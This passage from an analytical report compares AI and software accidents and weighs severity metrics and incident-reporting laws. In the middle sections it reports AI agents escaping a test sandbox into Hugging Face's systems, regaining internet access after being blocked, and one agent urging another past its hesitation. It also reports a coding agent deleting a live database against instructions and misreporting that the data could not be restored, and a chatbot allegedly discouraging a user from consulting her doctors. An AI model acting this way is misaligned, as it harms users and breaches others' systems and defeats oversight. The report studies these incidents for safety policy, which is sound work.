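By the same arithmetic, if conversations with ChatGPT raised the rate by only 1%, they would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, more than twice as many as the two MAX crashes, and these deaths could go unnoticed. If the conversations lowered the rate by 1%, because some people found comfort or were persuaded to get help, they would prevent as many. Lawsuits could not show which was happening, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits. Measuring excess deaths would not help much either. In New York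 in 2003, researchers knew exactly which two days to examine, whereas people began using chatbots gradually and for their own reasons.

### When the user is the only check

A user in crisis has fewer ways to catch bad advice than a trained operator. The technologists in Panama at least had charts, colleagues and patients who could complain. Someone alone with a chatbot at night has to judge its advice unaided and is also the person it may hurt. Illness or distress may already have weakened that person's judgement. The chatbot also responds to what the user writes, so its answers can start to resemble the user's own fears and may then seem to confirm them independently.

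The states suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT's agreeable design makes this worse by encouraging trust and reinforcing dangerous beliefs. If they are right, the fault is in the requirements, as with MCAS, because the program would be doing roughly what its designers had rewarded in a situation where that was dangerous.

Bowen Wan's case shows how a chatbot could also remove the other checks on its advice. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports her parents' claim that ChatGPT gave the 31-year-old software engineer a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and discouraged her from discussing it with her doctors. She died in February 2026. If the claim is true, the same conversation created the danger and discouraged her from seeking independent advice from the people most likely to notice it. OpenAI called the case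 heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, a model the company had withdrawn from ChatGPT one day after her death.

Some of these accidents left more time to intervene. Habib's parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI told neither them nor the authorities. NORAD's officers had only a few minutes, but they could telephone people whose job was to answer. A chatbot company has to decide which of millions of worrying conversations justify contacting a stranger's family. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, and some users would probably stop confiding in the chatbot.

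### What the agents reached

The largest known accident involving AI agents began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test computers from the internet, but the agents got out and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint against OpenAI that about 700 agents took part.

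According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, all of which seemed to relate to the test. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers did not lose data or service.

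This report counts the event as an accident because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, although it would have been a crime if a person had done it. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face investigator who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious. The attack may well have been "entirely foreseeable", as California says in its complaint, but that doesn't make it any less of an accident.

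Neither company stopped the agents quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI says its monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. California claims that OpenAI first learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face.

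Other agents had similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, and another that paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. Both events took place in June, but OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

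Ordinary customers have also lost data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was trying Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, as NORAD had done with its test computers after the 1979 alarm.

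None of these reports includes a death or injury, and costs are hard to find. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's review of its agents' activity at $500,000 a day, but it comes from a minor news site and deserves little weight. If OpenAI did spend that much every day from 21 July to 3 October, the review cost about $37 million, less than a tenth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. OpenAI also delayed some of its training, which may have cost far more.

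### Nineteen incidents or tens of thousands

Published counts of agent incidents differ even more than the counts of deaths from older software.

| What is counted | Number | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page | 19 | 16 October 2026 |
| Incidents OpenAI had made public, according to California | 27 | 16 November 2026 |
| Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, as it told California | More than 80 | 16 November 2026 |
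| Security incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating | Tens of thousands | 26 September 2026 |

The last figure comes from Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and most of those events are probably minor. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. There is also no agreed rule for what to include. After journalists revealed another incident, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

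Counts therefore depend heavily on how much each company publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's technical reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. OpenAI made a similar point in response to California's lawsuit, when a spokesman complained in a statement to CBS News that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

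The opposite error is to blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the FAA, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan and a router installation at the FAA.

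### Whether the old limits still hold

Most earlier software accidents killed few people because software could hurt people only through machines or other people, and because somebody usually stopped a visibly deadly fault after a few failures. Whether AI accidents follow the same pattern depends on whether both conditions still hold.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes what an AI system is capable of from its power to change the world. Even a very capable system needs machines, materials and the cooperation of institutions to do physical harm. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they can restrict a system's access, monitor it and add fail-safes that work even if it misbehaves.

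The record of driverless cars supports this argument. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later NHTSA's inquiry covers fewer than 3,000 vehicles. Uber sold its self-driving division two years after the death in Tempe, and Cruise's taxi service never recovered from an accident that killed nobody. The agent incidents fit the argument too, because all the known damage was to computers and data. Downloading hospital-bed statistics, for example, doesn't deprive patients of beds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months, but even he described the damage in financial terms, speaking of hundreds of billions of dollars.

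The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives the main reason for doubt. Agents act on their own, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. According to the review, published in February, AI systems were not yet capable enough for a serious loss of human control, though they were improving. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were in charge of part of the company's own research computers.

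The intrusion matters mainly for how it differed from an ordinary software fault, and less for the damage it did. MCAS could not leave the aircraft, and Power Peg could trade only through Knight's connections to the exchanges, so an engineer could have listed in advance everything that either might affect. OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had connected them to. Restricting access, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, is still sensible, but OpenAI's restrictions failed. When agents can get past their restrictions, the number of people exposed, which is part of the earlier breakdown of deaths, is much harder to know in advance.

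The agents also looked for other ways to continue after they were blocked, which the Therac-20's bug could not do once the circuits had stopped the beam. On 8 July OpenAI finished rebuilding a service that its agents had misused, and according to its own timeline, the agents regained internet access through it the same day. They were particularly persistent with tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued for days, without improving their scores, because they wrongly believed that the grading program required more.

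Copies of one model can also make each other's failures worse. The Waymos that passed school buses shared a fault but did not influence one another. OpenAI's agents exchanged what they had found. Once, an agent paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. This approval provided very little independent check, because both agents were pursuing the same kind of test answer.

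One bad month may not be typical, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and given them tasks that consisted of breaking into software. Its public products work under tighter restrictions. The company has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and tests, and it monitors them more closely. Better monitoring has not solved the problem of stopping agents, however. California alleges that when another agent got out on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. Knight's staff had similar trouble disconnecting SMARS in 2012.

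As with the false missile warnings, the lack of deaths is only weak evidence of safety. If each of 80 incidents had one chance in 100 of killing someone, there would still be about a 45% chance that nobody died. Most of these incidents probably carried a far smaller risk because the agents were looking for test answers and no dangerous machinery was involved, but that reflects the tasks OpenAI happened to set. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, observes that such events have so far taken place in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets". Incidents in markets would mostly put money at risk, but an agent that got into a hospital's records or an emergency telephone exchange could kill people by stopping a service they needed, even without controlling any machine.

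The first of the old limits has therefore held in every known agent incident, but the second looks noticeably weaker. People stopped flying the MAX after two highly visible crashes, whereas OpenAI's agents left no physical damage, and the company took months to discover some of what they had done.

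## Which severity metric fits AI accidents

OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems without killing anyone. The intrusion was less serious than an ordinary fatal car crash if severity is measured by deaths, but it could rank well above many fatal accidents if severity is measured by what might have happened.

A severity metric is a rule for ranking events by how bad they were or could have been. Governments use these metrics to decide which AI accidents companies must report, and insurers and forecasters need them too. The main candidates are deaths, economic losses, deaths converted into money, scales with several categories of harm, and potential severity, meaning how bad the event could have been. Each leaves out something important about AI accidents, so it is probably best to report deaths, economic losses and potential harm separately.

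### Ranking five accidents

Combining deaths and financial losses into one figure requires a value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation puts at $13.7 million for 2024. The table applies this value to five accidents. Older amounts are adjusted to 2024 dollars because American prices rose by about 70% between 2003 and 2024.

| Accident | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss plus deaths |
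|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | $23 billion | $27 billion |
| 2003 blackout | About 90 in New York City | $7–17 billion | $8–18 billion |
| CrowdStrike | None known | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Therac-25 | 3 | Perhaps $22 million | Perhaps $63 million |
| Hugging Face intrusion | None known | Perhaps $37 million | Perhaps $37 million |

The 737 MAX loss is Boeing's estimate of what the grounding cost it. It excludes payments to victims' families because including them would count the deaths twice. The Therac-25 loss is a guess that assumes AECL spent $2 million in today's money on each of its 11 machines. The Hugging Face figure is the poorly sourced estimate for OpenAI's review of its agents.

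The 737 MAX comes first and the blackout second in all three rankings, but the other accidents change places. The Therac-25 is third by deaths, last by money and fourth when we add the two. CrowdStrike is joint last by deaths and third in the other two.

Converting deaths into money mostly reproduces the ranking by economic loss, and the exact value assigned to a life hardly affects the result. For the Therac-25 to overtake CrowdStrike in the last column, each death would have to be valued at about $1.8 billion, or 130 times the official value. Even for the 737 MAX, deaths make up only about 17% of the combined total.

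The cost estimates matter much more. The $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage covers only large American companies. If the worldwide loss was $25 billion, the bottom of the range implied by Fitch's early figure, the outage would rank first by financial loss but behind the 737 MAX once we added deaths. At $30 billion, it would rank first on both measures. Fitch's implied range was probably too high, but nobody has a reliable worldwide figure to replace it.

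The death counts are uncertain too. If the blackout was as deadly everywhere as it was in New York, it killed about 560 people, more than the 737 MAX crashes did. If the CrowdStrike outage killed even four hospital patients, it killed more people than the Therac-25 overdoses did. The table also counts every death in full, although software was not the main cause of the blackout. About the only safe conclusion is that the 737 MAX crashes and the blackout were worse than the Therac-25 overdoses and the Hugging Face intrusion.

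### What each measure rewards

Deaths are the easiest measure to understand, and they need no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates. But a death count excludes injuries, including those of the Therac-25 patients who survived, and gives a terminally ill man's death the same weight as a child's. It also gives organisations an incentive not to investigate failures, because a telephone company that never traces its failed emergency calls will report fewer deaths than one that does.

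A monetary measure includes outages that a death count misses, and it adds up small losses across millions of people. However, the total depends heavily on which losses the estimator includes. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that poor-quality software cost $2.41 trillion in 2022. If each death is valued at $13.7 million, that equals about 176,000 deaths, over four times the annual toll on American roads. A combined ranking that used such broad totals would effectively rank accidents by economic loss alone.

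A severity metric that includes money can also count a safety measure as harm. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and their combined total is $27 billion because the grounding was so expensive. Suppose that regulators had instead let the plane keep flying, that a third crash had killed another 173 people, and that Boeing had then repaired the software at little cost. The combined total would be about $7 billion for 519 deaths, so a regulator who wanted a low total would have done better to allow the third crash.

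Agencies use the value of a statistical life to judge safety rules in advance. It was never meant to measure how bad a particular crash was, and it does so poorly. It also depends on what people can afford to pay to reduce their risk of death. Most of the people who died on Lion Air 610 were Indonesian. A value based on Indonesian incomes would be far below the American one, so using it would make the crash count as less severe because its victims were poorer.

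### Whether an outage costing billions would count

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a numerical threshold but applies it to few kinds of accident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident involving a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also have done one of the following:

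- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI agent with permission to publish software updates released one as faulty as CrowdStrike's, and companies lost $5.4 billion. The accident would not count under SB 53, because releasing a bad update is not on its list of qualifying conduct. If the agent had first escaped its restrictions, its conduct would qualify, but a court might still have to decide whether lost revenue is a loss of property, because the law does not specify. The law includes intangible property and excludes falls in share value. An earlier draft referred instead to "damage to rights in money or property" and had a threshold of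 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's RAISE Act the same threshold and list of conduct. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

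The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss for a "serious incident". An incident qualifies if it leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "irreversible" could exclude most outages. The CrowdStrike outage was almost entirely over within ten days, so a similar AI accident might not qualify because of its cost alone, while a serious injury to one patient would be enough.

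The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an ordinary AI incident more broadly. Its *Name it to tame it* includes any disruption of critical infrastructure and any harm to property or communities, permanent or not. The OECD reserves "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. The CrowdStrike outage was very expensive, but most of the organisations involved coped.

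OpenAI's threshold is the highest. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which capabilities require safeguards, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $90 billion, the top of the doubtful range of loss estimates for the CrowdStrike outage, would fall short. A threshold this high is understandable because OpenAI wrote the policy to prevent disasters, not to decide which accidents to report.

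The American military has one of the lowest thresholds. Under the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E (*System Safety*, 2012), a hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill one person or cause a loss of $10 million. The definition of loss lists repairs, replacement, environmental cleanup, injuries and fines, but not lost revenue. Most of CrowdStrike's cost would therefore not count, though repairs alone came to about $210 million, or 21 times the threshold, in the earlier illustration. A working group will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it, according to slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association.

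| Rule | Would a $5 billion outage count if AI caused it and nobody was hurt? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Only if the model's conduct was on the list and lost revenue is property |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Doubtful, unless the disruption was irreversible |
| OECD, AI incident | Yes |
| OECD, AI disaster | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No |
| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | Yes, if repairs cost at least $10 million |

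A small, deadly outage gives nearly the opposite results. In 2021 a fault in routing software at Orange, a French telephone company, stopped France's emergency numbers for seven hours. Bernardi and colleagues report that the outage indirectly caused five deaths. If an AI system had caused the outage, it would count as a serious incident in Europe and as catastrophic under the American military's classification, but fall far below the thresholds in California and New York.

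### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

A scale with several categories can include harms other than deaths and financial losses. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores AI incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and damage to democratic norms. It builds on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET had left severity for a later version of the taxonomy.

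MIT FutureTech, a research group, used five levels of the same kind in a survey of experts. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among the levels according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. If an event could cause several kinds of harm, they used the highest level that any of them reached. Three of the ten categories look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
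|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people's data |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people's data |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people's data |
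| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or worldwide loss of privacy |

The levels are too broad to distinguish most of the accidents discussed so far. The 737 MAX, the blackout and CrowdStrike are all at level 4, which would also include an accident that killed 900,000 people. The Therac-25 is at level 3, as is the Hugging Face intrusion if it did cost tens of millions of dollars. The financial column also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Boeing's loss from the grounding is in that range, although the deaths still put the accident at level 4.

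Comparisons between columns can be absurd. A leak of 1.1 million people's data is at the same level as several hundred thousand deaths. The scale's designers probably didn't consider these equally bad, but anyone who averages or charts the highest levels treats them as equal.

Taking the highest level also ignores how many kinds of harm an event causes. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a scale of this kind, as part of a wider set of criteria, to ten AI incidents. One was the use of xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The incident reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, even though regulators treated the harm as severe. The scale had no suitable category for distress or lost dignity, and no way to combine scores across categories.

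### Dollars per death

Any rule that puts a number of deaths beside a sum of money seems to imply a price for a life. Dividing the money by the number of people gives very different prices:

| Rule | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, bottom of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| MIT survey, bottom of level 4 | About 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
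| MIL-STD-882E, catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Very roughly $100 million |

The highest price is about 1,000 times the lowest. If these were real valuations, the MIT survey's value for a life would be less than 1% of the Department of Transportation's, and OpenAI's would be about seven times the Department's.

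It's a mistake to read these thresholds as prices for a life. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, records that New York reduced its threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the $1 billion unchanged. This doubled the implied price, but legislators made the change to bring the law closer to California's, not because they had decided lives were worth twice as much. Similarly, the 2012 revision of the military standard raised the sum set beside one death from $1 million to $10 million.

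An "or" threshold consists of two separate tests, and its authors can choose each number without thinking about the other. An airline that charges extra for a suitcase weighing over 23 kilograms or measuring over 158 centimetres has not decided how many centimetres a kilogram is worth. A rule that did express a trade-off would add the two kinds of harm together:

*"or" rule: report if people ÷ 50 is above 1, or if loss ÷ $1 billion is above 1*

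*trade-off rule: report if people ÷ 50 + loss ÷ $1 billion is above 1*

Suppose an accident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. Under the "or" rule, nobody has to report it, because the two results, 0.8 and 0.9, are both below 1. The trade-off rule adds them to get 1.7, so the developer would have to report it. The "or" rule is simpler to apply, but it misses accidents that are bad in both ways without being extreme in either.

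The ratio still matters to anyone who uses the results. A single financial crash could cause a $100 billion loss, which is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. If an expert in the MIT survey gives a risk a 5% chance of reaching level 5, we can't tell whether the expert fears a million deaths or a sharp fall in the stock market, and a reader who assumes it means deaths may be badly misled.

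### Scoring a near miss

Potential severity is the only measure on which a false nuclear alarm scores above zero. Several frameworks already separate potential harm from actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly do so. The difficulty is deciding how bad the harm could have been.

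Under the military standard, engineers first choose a severity category for the worst outcome a hazard could produce, then a probability level, from frequent to improbable (generally less than one in a million). A grid combines the two into a risk level, so a catastrophic but improbable hazard has a medium risk. Engineers can use this method before anything has gone wrong, but it doesn't distinguish very large disasters from single deaths, because the top category starts at one death and has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million, although the expected deaths are 0.000001 and 100.

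Multiplying the probability by the harm solves that problem but requires a probability nobody knows. The earlier figure of 1,000 expected deaths per serious nuclear alarm assumed that one alarm in 100,000 would lead to war. At one in a million, the figure would be 100, and we can't tell from a record of harmless alarms which is closer to the truth.

Another approach is to change one fact and work out what would have happened. If the collision-avoidance equipment on one aircraft had failed during the 2004 shutdown at Palmdale, two airliners might have collided, killing a few hundred people. If the officers at one command post had believed their display during the false nuclear alarm of June 1980, others would still have checked the sensors, and only the president could have ordered a launch. This method is harder to abuse because the assessor can't assume several misfortunes at once. But it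 ranks Palmdale above the nuclear alarm, which may be right for the most likely outcome but not for the worst one.

It therefore seems better to describe potential harm by the worst harm within reach and the safeguards still in place to prevent it. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the worst harm within reach was probably the loss or corruption of models and data that many other companies use. Deaths would have required further steps that no agent is known to have attempted. But few safeguards remained, because neither company stopped the agents in time and the agents' own choice of targets did much to limit the harm. This evidence makes it hard to justify either a high score for potential deaths or a low score for loss of control.

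Gomez and colleagues used a similar test for near misses, asking whether each one had revealed a weakness that could affect other systems or countries. One of their cases was Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which are codes that let a program use an account. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but it could have been level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. Using the test, Gomez and colleagues classified the case as an alert, one step below a full escalation.

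As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses in general. California's law is a partial exception. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside tests designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face intrusion killed and injured nobody, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind, and it may not qualify even then, because breaking out of a test network does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

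California's law requires companies to report even fewer model thefts than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They object that the law counts the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the chapter on whistleblowers. The chapter on mandatory reports omits property damage, so a theft that cost billions but injured nobody would not be reportable as a theft of weights.

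Companies also have an incentive to understate potential harm, because giving their own near miss a high score invites an investigation, while campaigners have an incentive to overstate it. Aviation reduces this problem by investigating near misses under a principle of not assigning blame. AI companies that face lawsuits from several states may be slow to trust such a promise.

### What the Horizon scandal cost

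Counting deaths and financial losses misses most of the harm from some software accidents. From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing. The Post Office trusted Horizon's figures and demanded that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, repay the supposed shortfalls. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data, and more than 200 went to prison. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

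A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation to over 7,000 people. People went to prison because prosecutors, judges and juries acted on Horizon's output. As in Panama, they had little independent evidence to check the computer's figures against.

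The 13 deaths come to about $180 million at the American value of a statistical life. Adding £1 billion (about $1.3 billion) brings the total to about $1.5 billion. By this measure, the CrowdStrike outage, which mostly stranded passengers and idled office workers, was more than three times as bad as a failure that led to hundreds of wrongful convictions and ruined thousands of people.

The financial part of that total is also a poor measure of the harm. For years the scandal cost the Post Office relatively little, because sub-postmasters were paying it for shortfalls that did not exist. The cost appeared only when the government began to compensate them. More generous compensation therefore makes an accident look worse, and if the government had paid nothing, a ranking based on public spending would barely have included Horizon.

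On the MIT scale, 13 deaths would put Horizon at level 3. The convictions would probably also reach level 3, which covers major rights violations affecting thousands. If compensation counts as a financial loss, it would raise the overall score to level 4, so money would determine the result even though it is the least important part of the case. Readers would still learn much more from all ten scores than from the highest alone.

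Horizon's harm also accumulated over about 16 years, so there was no single incident to report. The same is true of the harm chatbots may do. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed signs of a possible mental health crisis. SB 53's threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If 80 separate agent incidents each destroyed $20 million of property, they would total $1.6 billion, but none would reach the threshold.

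European rules for banks and other financial companies are better suited to this problem. According to Gomez and colleagues, the rules require companies to combine incidents with the same cause. They also use much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss of more than €100,000. For harm that never stops, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring its rate for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. This would work only if companies agreed on what to count and measured it continuously, but today's disclosures are occasional snapshots. This approach would also leave the usual rate of harm unreported, however high.

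### One number or several

Insurers, governments and forecasters have good reasons to want a single number for severity. An insurer must turn every claim into money, and a government with a limited budget has to compare an accident that killed ten people with one that cost $1 billion. Forecasters need an outcome they can check, and "a level 4 accident before 2030" is easier to check than a written description.

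The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that insurers helped to establish, grades major cyber events from category 1 to category 5 by their cost to British organisations and the number of organisations affected. It put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 organisations affected. This single score works well for insured losses because an insurance contract can refer to a category that an outside body decides. But the scale doesn't count deaths, so a failure that killed several hospital patients and cost little would get a low category or none. It would therefore be a poor guide to AI accidents in general.

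The strongest argument for reporting deaths and money separately is that readers can combine the two figures later but can't easily split a total. Someone who knows that an accident killed 346 people and cost $23 billion can apply any value of life, or refuse to apply one. Someone who knows only that its score was $27 billion can't tell whether it killed nobody or nearly 2,000 people. Separate figures also show which parts of an estimate are uncertain. For the CrowdStrike outage, that is mainly the money. For the 2003 blackout, it is both the deaths and the money, and for the Hugging Face intrusion, it is mostly what could have happened.

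Reporting more than one figure would add little work. The OECD framework by Perset and colleagues has 29 items, only seven of them mandatory, and already has a separate group for the type, severity and impact of the harm. Forecasters would also lose little by making one forecast for accidents with more than 50 deaths and another for accidents with losses above $1 billion. Each would be clearer than a single forecast that covers either outcome.

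Reporting separate figures lets people choose whichever one makes an accident look as small or large as they want. A company would no doubt rather discuss a near miss's death toll than the harm it could have caused. A fixed order would help, with deaths first, then direct financial loss, then the worst harm that could have occurred and the safeguards that remained. Each figure should have a range, and the death count should also come with the rule used to attribute deaths to software. A short description should then cover anything the figures leave out, such as the convictions in the Horizon case.
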